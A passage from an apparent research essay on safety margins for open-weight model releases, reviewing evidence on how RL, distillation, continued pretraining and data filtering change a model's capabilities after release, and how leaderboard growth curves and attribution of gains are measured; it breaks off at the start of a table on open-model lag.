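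A developer worried about a specialized skill should therefore include expert time when estimating what a given budget can achieve. It should also check whether anyone has published a suitable dataset or test, because each one saves everyone who comes later a large expense.

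## Whether pretraining limits what later training can add

Many of the improvements described so far were surprisingly cheap. One possible explanation is that pretraining had already given the models their abilities and later training only brought them out. If so, a developer could bring out those abilities before release and learn how much anyone else could improve the model. The evidence partly supports this explanation for short runs of reinforcement learning, which mostly make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The evidence doesn't support it for distillation or continued pretraining.

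### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of the idea comes from *LIMA* (2023), which calls it the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training. To test this, the LIMA team collected 1,000 varied prompts with answers in the uniform style of a helpful assistant, and another 300 prompts for evaluation.

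The hypothesis would make safety margins much easier to set. Let *U* be the score a model would get on release day if someone elicited everything that pretraining had put into it. Then

*G*(*T*, *B*) ≤ *U* − *c*

for any period and any budget. Better teachers and cheaper chips would help people reach *U* sooner, but nothing would take them past it. A developer that elicited its model thoroughly would measure a *c* close to *U* and would need almost no margin.

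Some later results fit the hypothesis. The s1 project needed only 1,000 examples, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when its rewards were random. But *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) points out that LIMA and its follow-ups mainly tested conversation, where a cosmetic change can make an answer much better. On other tasks, the paper found that scores kept rising with the number of examples, following a power law, and that models could learn new knowledge after pretraining. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated the superficial changes made by alignment training from the rest. The superficial changes alone made a base model safer and less toxic, but it still scored below the fully trained model on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

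Part of the disagreement is about what the hypothesis means. Critics have taken it to imply that scores should level off after very little training, while supporters point to how few examples people need or how few weights they have to change. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes a common measure, the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a given score on a task. It finds that post-training makes strong performance reachable with far shorter programs. On this reading, the hypothesis describes how much someone has to add to a model to get a result, and no longer implies a ceiling *U*.

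### Comparing models over many attempts

With reinforcement learning, researchers can test this more directly by comparing which problems a model solves before and after training. A single attempt at each problem could miss those that the base model solves only rarely, so researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (pass@1), its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Training that raised pass@1 on such problems from 1% to 50% would add only about eight points to pass@256.

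Making exactly *k* attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually make a larger number, *n*, count the *m* that succeed, and calculate the chance that *k* of them picked at random would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If one of four attempts succeeded, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The score on a whole test is the average over its problems.

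Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to models that other groups had trained with RLVR, including versions of Llama 3.1 8B and several sizes of Qwen2.5. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. This happened in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32B base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

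The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage it solved.

| Training steps | Practiced problems, pass@1 | Practiced problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
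| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell even on the problems used in training. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already produce, but makes it less likely to produce some of the rarer ones. In a separate comparison on AIME 2024, an RLVR-trained version of the same model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once. The base model solved those 19 and four more.

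Repeated training on the same problems may explain some of the decline. At 128 problems per step, the model would have gone through its training set almost 29 times in 450 steps, which could easily make its answers less varied.

Even if RLVR adds nothing new, it could still make a model much more capable in practice. After 450 training steps, the model solved 28.3% of new problems in one attempt, whereas the base model had solved 69.1% at least once in 256 attempts. All six reinforcement learning algorithms the team compared left a gap of more than 40 points. Closing that gap would be a large practical gain even if no more problems became solvable, because a user who can't tell which of 256 answers is right gets little from one good answer among them. So it would be a serious mistake to choose a small safety margin on the grounds that RLVR adds nothing new.

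The limit also doesn't apply to distillation. DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored well above the base model across the range of attempts tested, and Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that distillation had added new ways of reasoning from the teacher model.

### Right answers by luck

Pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of solving a given problem within 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO. An 8B model from DeepSeek judged each solution several times, and the team checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems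 by hand.

The base model caught up as usual by the ordinary measure, but by the stricter one the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. Its lead was especially clear on the 2025 problems, which came out after Qwen2.5. The lead was much less apparent on two easier tests, and there was none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that this was because the model's DAPO training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

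They also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20% of the time, and that one attempt in ten is sound. The average reward is then 0.27. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with this average, so on average it reinforces sound attempts and slightly discourages unsound ones. The team acknowledges that the argument fails when a bad habit produces right answers more often than good reasoning does.

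Lucky guesses can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results, though. They read the base model's reasoning on AIME problems it rarely solved and found at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess will almost never pass a full set of tests. It seems likely that pass@k overstates base models' ability on AIME in particular, and that short RLVR runs add few new solutions elsewhere.

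### Longer training

Another objection is that the runs were too short. Nvidia's ProRL project trained a model for much longer, and its developers argued that earlier studies had stopped after a few hundred steps, before the model had time to find new ways of reasoning. They started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model and used several techniques to keep its answers varied, such as periodically resetting the reference copy that limits how far training can move the model.

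*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, later tested ProRL and its starting model on the same 3,404 questions, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never did, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these differences are due to chance, since a question that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts has only about a one-in-three chance of being solved in 4,096. But chance alone should produce gains about as often as losses, and losses outnumbered gains in all eight pairs of models compared.

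ProRL's gains were real on some tasks. It kept its lead over the starting model on three kinds of puzzle, including one form of graph coloring, up to the largest number of attempts tested. On another graph-coloring task, it solved 96% of the problems in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, although both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Only 9 of the 48 newly solved questions were in mathematics, where the starting model had already been trained heavily. This suggests that reinforcement learning adds more in subjects that earlier training neglected, so a developer that has neglected a dangerous subject may not be able to count on its model staying bad at it.

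One of the paper's comparisons deserves little weight. The starting model solved 93.3% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in 8,192 attempts, compared with 83.3% for the first version of ProRL. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would score over 99.9% on that measure.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, try to reconcile the two sides by dividing training into two stages. Their analysis concerns the score that a model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The expected change in a token's score is

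learning rate × *p* × (*A* − average advantage)

where *p* is the token's current probability and *A* is its advantage. Other things being equal, a token with a probability of 0.001 moves 300 times more slowly than one with a probability of 0.3. Early training therefore strengthens good tokens that are already common and leaves better but rare ones where they were. Once a common token is close to certain, it has little further to rise. If the model then happens to try the better token, that token gains at the common one's expense, and the model begins to solve new problems.

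The mechanism is plausible, but Yao and colleagues demonstrate it on a toy problem with only three possible actions. With real models, they tested a related change in which the model learns only from its below-average attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 stayed at 46.7% with ordinary GRPO and rose to 66.7% with this change, a difference of six problems out of 30. This is evidence that the algorithm matters, not that long training eventually helps. Wu and colleagues observed nearly the opposite order on two tests. The model could solve more problems partway through training, but by the end it could solve fewer than at the start.

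### Help from a teacher and from real tasks

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from problems it always fails. In June 2026, Cai, Fang and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They had the model attempt each training problem 256 times to find those it solved rarely or never. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the team fine-tuned the model on the solutions before continuing with ordinary GRPO. They repeated the cycle three times on each of five models.

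Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. The trained models solved 226 of these, but the number unsolved fell only to 350, so they also failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

The teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing step, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning can do this alone. The starting scores are suspiciously low. One of the five models was the same DeepSeek 8B model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge mathematical reasoning. It solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt, although DeepSeek's older 7B model had solved more than half in DeepSeek's own tests. The test settings probably hid much of the newer model's ability, perhaps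 by cutting off long answers, and some of the apparent gain may come from learning to finish in time. Still, a few dozen teacher solutions per round cost very little, so a developer can't assume that others will use reinforcement learning without a teacher.

The most relevant evidence from a large commercial run comes from Cursor. As Cursor trained Composer 2 with reinforcement learning, the model's average score and its best-of-*K* score (the best of *K* attempts) both rose on held-out tasks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* concludes that training was increasing the range of problems the model could solve as well as its reliability. The strength of this evidence depends on *K*, which Cursor doesn't specify in its discussion of the result. If *K* was small, the result doesn't conflict with the findings of Yue and colleagues, whose trained models also beat their base models at small numbers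 of attempts.

However, there are good reasons to think Cursor's run could have gone further than the academic ones. Composer 2 never trained on the same problem twice, and it worked in realistic software environments that responded to each of its actions. Yue and colleagues had named this kind of extended interaction as a possible way past the limit they observed.

### Knowledge that pretraining left out

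All of these experiments concern reasoning. Missing knowledge is a different problem, because a model can combine steps it knows into a new solution but can rarely guess an arbitrary fact. A model told only whether each guess is right might need billions of attempts to find a particular ten-digit phone number, while a single sentence of text would supply it. Reinforcement learning is therefore a poor way to teach facts, so a developer might hope to limit a released model by keeping a dangerous subject out of its pretraining data.

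O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by pretraining several 6.9B-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For some of them, the team first removed documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents, including much harmless biology, and filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions from the biology part of WMDP. The team had first dropped many of those questions because a model can get 46% of the full set right by always choosing the longest answer.

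The team then trained the filtered models further on text about the missing subject. The models were substantially resistant to relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred steps. The difference makes sense if those safeguards mostly suppress knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from scratch.

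The filtered models still answered questions on the subject well when given a passage that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model that depends on a search tool may offer limited extra help, since a person could read the same documents. That is reasonable if the model only retrieves isolated facts, but less so if it reasons well enough to combine many documents and apply them to a particular problem.

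The relearning test was also small compared with what a company or government could do. Each run used 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $70. Meta used over 1,600 times as much text to turn Llama 2 into Code Llama. The models were weak by current standards, and a larger one might relearn faster. The study shows that filtering can make a subject much more expensive to restore, but it doesn't show how expensive.

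### Limits on methods, budgets and weights

The best-supported limit applies to a cheap method, short runs of RLVR without a teacher. A few hundred steps mostly make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve, and can reduce the number of problems it can solve overall. Someone with the same small budget can often get past this limit by distilling a stronger model.

Pretraining also strongly affects how much capability a given budget can add. Ye and colleagues' examples helped a newer Qwen model far more than an older one, and filtered models learned less from 300 million tokens than one might expect. So *U* is better written as *U*(*B*), a ceiling that depends on the budget. A developer can estimate this ceiling for small budgets by trying the known methods, though new teachers and methods will raise it over time.

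I see no good evidence of a fixed limit on how capable an open-weight model can become through later training. People can continue pretraining the model, which is a strong reason to doubt that any limit exists below the capacity of the network itself.

Continued pretraining is the same process as the original pretraining and can change every weight. With enough compute, someone else can later teach the network anything the developer could have taught it by adding more text to the original run, provided they have the same text. In the worst case, the released weights don't help, and they have to train the same network from scratch. Restoring a missing ability should therefore cost no more than roughly what pretraining cost, plus the cost of finding the data. The size of the network still limits what it can learn, but testing the released checkpoint can't reveal that limit.

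Thorough elicitation before release is still worth doing, and pass@k is a useful part of it. If a model solves 10% of a set of dangerous tasks in one attempt and 69% in 256, the developer should expect cheap training to close some of that gap and should set its safety margin accordingly. The tasks need answers that are hard to guess, because on a test with four options per question, such as WMDP, random guessing would reach 99% at pass@16. Even on a good test, the pass@256 score is not an upper bound, because distillation has taken models past it and continued pretraining can add knowledge that no number of attempts would have revealed.

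## Measuring growth and dividing it between weights, teachers and data

Testing a checkpoint before release can't establish an upper limit on what other people will later get out of it, so a developer has to forecast from the history of earlier models. Ideally, the developer would know how the best score anyone got from one fixed set of weights rose each year. The public data nearly provide this. Even with a complete record, people could disagree about how much of the rise came from the weights and how much from teachers and data that appeared after release.

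### The growth curve

Choose one checkpoint, one test and one harness. For each date *t*, take the checkpoint and every derivative that people have made from it so far, and keep the best score:

*M*(*t*) = max *s*(*d*), with the maximum taken over every *d* that exists by date *t*

The growth by that date is *M*(*t*) − *M*(0). If the original scores 40 and three successive derivatives score 55, 50 and 58, the values of *M* are 40, 55, 55 and 58. *M* never falls, because people can keep using an older derivative that works better.

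With a fixed harness, the curve measures only the gain from changes to the weights. The gain *G* that a margin has to cover also includes the effect of better harnesses, so a developer would want a second curve that uses the best harness available on each date. Both curves leave out systems that nobody tested.

Luck pushes up the curve of best scores. Suppose 100 derivatives all have a true ability of 50% on a test of 30 questions. Chance gives their scores a standard deviation of about 9 points, and if their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 73%. On a test of 500 questions, the best would score about 56%. Derivatives of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller, but retesting each new record-holder on fresh questions is still worthwhile.

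### The Open LLM Leaderboard

For about two years, the best source of such scores was the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that a team there started it after struggling to reproduce published results, many of which came from prompts and settings that suited the model. The leaderboard gave every model the same questions in the same order, using the same version of the test software. Anyone could submit a derivative, and Hugging Face reports evaluating over 11,000 models since 2023.

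The scores don't form one continuous series. By June 2024, models had reached human-level scores on three of the six original tests, and Hugging Face replaced all six with a harder set. It closed the leaderboard to submissions on 13 March 2025. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) says the leaderboard's creators thought it was becoming obsolete as models got better at reasoning and at working as agents.

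The next day, the Hugging Face user burtenshaw recommended several successors in a post, including Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. One commenter complained that these covered only the model providers' own models, leaving independent developers nowhere to compare theirs. If so, public testing of derivatives shrank just as reasoning distillation began to raise their scores.

While it was running, the leaderboard also lacked several of the largest open-weight models and did not list the sizes of fine-tuning datasets, according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which used its data.

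*Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (Vake, Šinik and colleagues, 2025) uses the original six tests to plot something close to *M*(*t*). Vake and colleagues grouped fine-tuned models by base model and recorded how many days after the base model's release each improvement in the average score came. Llama 3 8B improved by more than 10% within a few days. Mistral 7B and the 7B version of LLaMA 1 improved by about 15% over a longer period, and Microsoft's Phi-3 hardly improved at all. The researchers conclude that the community exhausts most of the helpful approaches in about a month.

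I would not base a three-year margin on that month, because it comes from data in which each gain is divided by the logarithm of the number of derivatives. Dividing this way is a reasonable allowance for effort, but a margin has to cover the unadjusted gain. Llama 3 had also been out for only about two months when Hugging Face changed the tests, and the whole series predates training on the long solutions written by reasoning models.

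In a later series, by contrast, Guha and colleagues trained four successive versions from the same checkpoint, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the last still added almost 15 points on AIME 2025, nine months after the model's release. At least in mathematics, growth can evidently resume when a new method arrives, even long after the first month.

A chart of the best open model each month would mislead in the other direction. *Understanding LLM Development Through Longitudinal Study* (2024) followed a Korean version of the leaderboard for eleven months. When a pretrained model did much better than its predecessors, instruction-tuned models improved by a similar amount about a week later. When pretrained models stopped improving in April 2024, the tuned ones did too. Much of the progress on a leaderboard therefore comes from people moving to new base models, so it is a poor measure of how much any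 one model has improved.

### The near-best score for a given amount of pretraining

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of near-best scores. They combined about 5,000 existing results with results from about 2,400 models they tested in the leaderboard's pipeline, with releases up to March 2026. For each test and each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of post-trained models should exceed. They then checked whether a line fitted to one period of a few months still fitted the next.

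The line held well on four of the six tests, which covered knowledge, science and reasoning. The share of newer models above it stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%, though that range is loose, since it allows up to twice as many models above the line as intended. On the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, the line kept rising.

The study also compared the line with the scores of base models before post-training. Base models were already close to the line on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test MMLU, but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions. A developer should probably expect more growth on dangerous tasks that require reasoning than on questions that test recall.

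The line covers every base model pretrained with a given amount of compute, so it can rise because newer bases are better, even if nobody improves the old ones. It still doesn't show how much one set of weights improves. Zhang and colleagues tested both new families and later derivatives of families already on the leaderboard, which makes it possible to separate gains from new bases from improvements to old ones. They chose the top 2% because outliers are common. That makes sense for planning a training run, but a safety margin has to cover the outliers if their scores are real.

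### Family trees and download counts

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and draws family trees from the tags that link derivatives to their parents. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models in five generations. Of the base model's 18 direct derivatives, only two had derivatives of their own. The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

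The dataset has no test scores, so an S-shaped curve in it does not show how a model's capability grew. A thousand near-identical uploads make a tree much larger without improving the best model in it, while a single late derivative made with a new method may raise the best score by 15 points.

The trees also depend on what people choose to declare. Only 67% of the models have a model card, the page that describes a model, and about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording marks them as automatically generated. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts a derivative only if it is tagged with a base model on the report's list and has more than five downloads. That rule is sensible for measuring adoption, but it could exclude an excellent model that nobody has noticed, like the ones Kahana and colleagues found.

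Long chains of derivatives are especially hard to trace. Hugging Face says some top leaderboard entries went through more than 20 rounds of fine-tuning or merging. If each round had a 90% chance of recording its parent correctly, only 12% of 20-step chains would have a complete record. Most downloads are of models with a much shorter history. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% went to models derived in two or more rounds.

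Download counts are even less informative about capability. Linåker and colleagues cite research in which 1% of models accounted for 99% of downloads, so the totals mostly reflect a few popular releases. The totals also exclude private derivatives such as Composer 2.

### Errors in the scores

Test questions in the training data can make growth look too large or too small. Hugging Face found that some fine-tuning datasets included questions from two of the leaderboard's original tests, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA. Training on those questions inflates a derivative's score. But if the original model was already trained on the test questions, as Qwen2.5 apparently was with MATH-500, its starting score is too high and later growth can look too small. However, Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination in frontier models' AIME 2025 results and found no clear evidence that it had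 inflated them.

A test that is too easy flattens the measured growth curve. If the best derivative scores 97 out of 100, no later one can add more than three points, however capable it is. Differences between models can also shrink when scores are well below the maximum. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* points out that Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although broader tests separate them more clearly.

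Starting scores that understate a model's ability can make it appear to improve when it hasn't. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* announced in February 2025 that Hugging Face had re-scored all 3,751 submitted models because its mathematics grading software had rejected some correct answers over their format. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the correction raised the average score on the mathematics test by 4.66 points and moved some models more than 200 places.

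Individual models could lose far more than the average. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes asked about a large gap between that model's mathematics score and its base model's. The maintainers replied that the model did not follow the format of the sample questions. A derivative trained only to use the expected format would have appeared to gain a great deal of mathematical ability.

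Sometimes a model holds information but fails to use it in its answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open-weight base models whether statements, including negated ones, were true. A probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity) could separate true from false statements almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. A growth curve would show this improvement as new capability, although the information was already in the weights.

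Post-training does not always bring out what a model knows. In the same study, probes again did well at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but post-training made the models' own answers worse on average.

### Kimi K2.5 in two harnesses

Composer 2 was Cursor's first model built on Kimi K2.5. The size of its gain over Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual depends on whether Kimi's starting score comes from Cursor's harness or Moonshot's.

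| Starting score for Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 65.1, in Cursor's harness | 73.7 | 8.6 |
| 73.0, reported by Moonshot | 73.7 | 0.7 |

The 7.9-point difference between the two gains comes from the harness. Other models also scored lower in Cursor's harness than in their developers' tests, but usually by less. GLM-5 lost 6.4 points, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 2.0. Composer 2 had trained in Cursor's harness, so some of its 8.6-point gain probably comes from familiarity with the tools. Cursor's report describes the two models' performance on this test as similar.

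On the fixed-harness curve, the growth is 8.6 points. But a safety margin should start from the best score anyone could get on release day, which was at least 73.0. Measured from there, the best known score rose by only 0.7 points, to 73.7. Nobody has published a score for Composer 2 in Moonshot's harness. If that harness helped Composer 2 as much as it helped Kimi, Composer 2 would score 81.6 and the gain would again be 8.6 points. If training made Composer 2 dependent on Cursor's tools, it might score below 73.7 in Moonshot's harness.

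Cursor's training achieved more than you would infer from the 0.7 alone. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is large whether measured from Cursor's score for Kimi K2.5 (14.4 points) or from the 50.8 that Moonshot reported (10.9 points). On SWE-bench Multilingual, the later Composer 2.5 scored 6.8 points above even Moonshot's figure for Kimi.

### Two bases and two recipes

Once the growth is known, people will want to divide it up. Call everything that others add to a released model the recipe, including the teacher, the data and the training method. The simplest experiment applies an old and a new recipe to an old and a new base model, which gives four scores:

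| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Old base | *w* | *x* |
| New base | *y* | *z* |

The main effect of each factor is its average effect across the two versions of the other factor. The interaction is how much more the new recipe helps the new base than it helps the old base.

Recipe's main effect = ½ [(*x* − *w*) + (*z* − *y*)]

Base's main effect = ½ [(*y* − *w*) + (*z* − *x*)]

Interaction = (*z* − *y*) − (*x* − *w*)

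The two main effects always add up to the total improvement, *z* − *w*. Zeng and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments provide all four scores for Mistral 7B (2023) and Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024). In these experiments, the old recipe is no further training.

| | School mathematics | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B before training (*w*) | 21.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B after training (*x*) | 75.0 | 15.8 | 0.2 |
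| Qwen2.5-7B before training (*y*) | 88.2 | 64.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training (*z*) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 15.6 |
| Recipe's main effect | 28.65 | 12.6 | 7.75 |
| Base's main effect | 41.85 | 61.4 | 7.85 |
| Interaction | −50.3 | 2.0 | 15.1 |

The interaction is strongly negative on the easy test, near zero on the middle one and positive on the hard one. Qwen had little left to gain in school mathematics, and Mistral was too weak to gain anything on AIME. The result also depends on the unit of measurement. On MATH-500, Qwen gained slightly more points, but the odds of a correct answer rose more than fourfold for Mistral and about twofold for Qwen. The comparison is also imperfect because Zeng and colleagues gave the weaker models easier training problems.

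Ye and colleagues ran a closer comparison with their 817 worked solutions, using two Qwen models with the same architecture and size. On AIME 2024, the older Qwen1.5-32B scored 10.0 after training. The newer Qwen2.5-32B scored 16.5 before training and 57.1 after it. They did not report the older model's score before training, *w*, so the interaction is

57.1 − 16.5 − 10.0 + *w* = 30.6 + *w*

A score can't be negative, so the interaction is at least 30.6 points. On MATH-500 the scores were 60.4, 79.4 and 94.8, so the interaction is *w* − 45.0. Without *w*, we can't tell whether it is positive or negative.

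The answer also depends on the choice of old recipe. Training the newer model on 100,000 older-style solutions gave an AIME score of 6.5. If those solutions were the old recipe, the interaction would be at least 40.6.

### Why there is no single correct split

Suppose the older Qwen model scored zero on AIME before training. The total improvement is then 57.1 points, and there are two ways to get there:

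| Order of changes | Credit to the new base | Credit to the new data |
|---|---|---|
| New base first, then new data | 16.5 | 40.6 |
| New data first, then new base | 47.1 | 10.0 |

Both rows add up to 57.1 points, and the results don't favor either one. The new base alone adds 16.5 points, the new data alone add 10.0, and the remaining 30.6 appear only when the two are combined. Averaging the two rows gives 31.8 points to the base and 25.3 to the data, the same as the main effects. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It treats the two factors evenly because of a convention about fairness, not because of anything measured in the models.

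Separating the teacher from the data means comparing three factors instead of two. With two versions of each, there are eight combinations to score, and the factors can be changed in six orders. The teacher also writes much of the data, so a fair test would have two teachers answer the same questions. The value of good data also depends on the base model. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) applied Ye and colleagues' dataset and a lower-quality one to several base models, and found that the better dataset's advantage shrank as the base model got stronger.

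### Release decisions and credit for progress

The release condition, *c* + *G* ≤ *K*, doesn't require dividing growth between the weights, the teacher and the data, because a derivative that passes the threshold does so whichever of them gets the credit. A developer might fairly say that Llama 3.1 8B learned most of its competition mathematics from DeepSeek's R1, but Meta's margin would still have had to cover that gain.

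A developer may also ask what difference its release makes. Most new teachers and datasets will appear whether or not it publishes its weights, so it should compare its model with the older one after training both with the later recipe. In the Qwen example, that difference is *z* − *x*, or 47.1 points. A comparison made before the new dataset existed would have given *y* − *w*, at most 16.5 points, and left out the interaction. The 47.1-point estimate could still be too low if a popular release leads people to build datasets they would not otherwise have made.

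For assigning credit, the gain from better pretraining alone is *y* − *w*, and the gain from better data alone is *x* − *w*. An honest account would report both figures and the interaction. One could defensibly credit most of the gain in the same experiment to pretraining or to the 817 examples, which may be why arguments about it go on so long.

### Retesting frozen checkpoints every year

Researchers could fill most of these gaps with one fairly simple study:

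1. Choose about eight released checkpoints of different sizes and ages, and store the exact files.
2. Every year, have a team improve each checkpoint as much as it can at fixed budgets, such as $1,000 and $100,000, using any teacher, data and method then available.
3. Apply the earlier years' recipes to newly released checkpoints as well, so that every combination of base and recipe has a score.
4. Test everything in one unchanging harness and again in the best harness of that year.
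5. Keep the questions private, add new and harder ones each year, and run the original checkpoints on them to keep the scores comparable.
6. Record working hours and failed attempts along with the cost of the successful run.

AI agents could do some of the training, as they do in PostTrainBench, provided the team counts better agents as part of each year's recipe. The team still couldn't afford some projects, including any on the scale of Composer 2.5.

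The team wouldn't have to wait years for its first results, because many old checkpoints and datasets are still available. Training four base models from different years with each of four yearly recipes would take 16 runs. If each run cost $3,500, the estimated cost of OpenThinker3's final run, the computing would cost about $56,000. The reconstruction would make past results look somewhat better than they were, because researchers now know which of the old recipes worked.

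Mathematics would be the easiest place to start, but a developer setting a margin needs the same curve for the dangerous skill itself. For that skill, the team should publish the scores but keep the trained models and datasets private, because releasing them would add to the growth the study is measuring.

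## Whether newer open models make an old release irrelevant

A developer can argue that other people's improvements to its model add no risk, because better open models keep arriving and anyone who wants capability will download the newest one. Suppose a model scores 52 on a dangerous skill at release and its best derivative scores 60 a year later. If another developer has meanwhile published a model that scores 65, the derivative gives nobody an ability they couldn't get more easily from that model.

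The argument gets stronger if people use the same training methods on the newer model. Training on Ye and colleagues' worked solutions helped a newer Qwen model far more than an older one, so someone with a good method has little reason to use it on an old model. A safety margin would then need to cover only the capability gains made before a better open model appears, perhaps within a few months.

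This argument works well for a model that already trails other open models, as long as releases continue, but poorly for the first open model to come near a dangerous level of capability.

### Marginal risk

The argument is an extension of the idea of marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define this as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology, such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

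1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that would exist without open models.
3. Assess the defenses that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues looked at studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most did not clearly assess the marginal risk. They thought this risk was low in some cases, including automated searches for software flaws, but expected it to change as models and defenses changed. Their judgment about software flaws is now out of date.

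The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took a similar approach that July. According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights. NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring instead. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that open models' capabilities were difficult to extrapolate, and that the marginal risks would be extremely difficult to quantify even with a perfect forecast.

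Neither source goes as far as the replacement argument. Kapoor and colleagues compare open models with closed models and older technology, and their second step excludes open models from the baseline. The replacement argument includes them, even those that nobody has released yet.

### How quickly open models catch up

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from each open release to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared.

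Other groups have measured the lag differently. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index for cyber skills.

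| Measure | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
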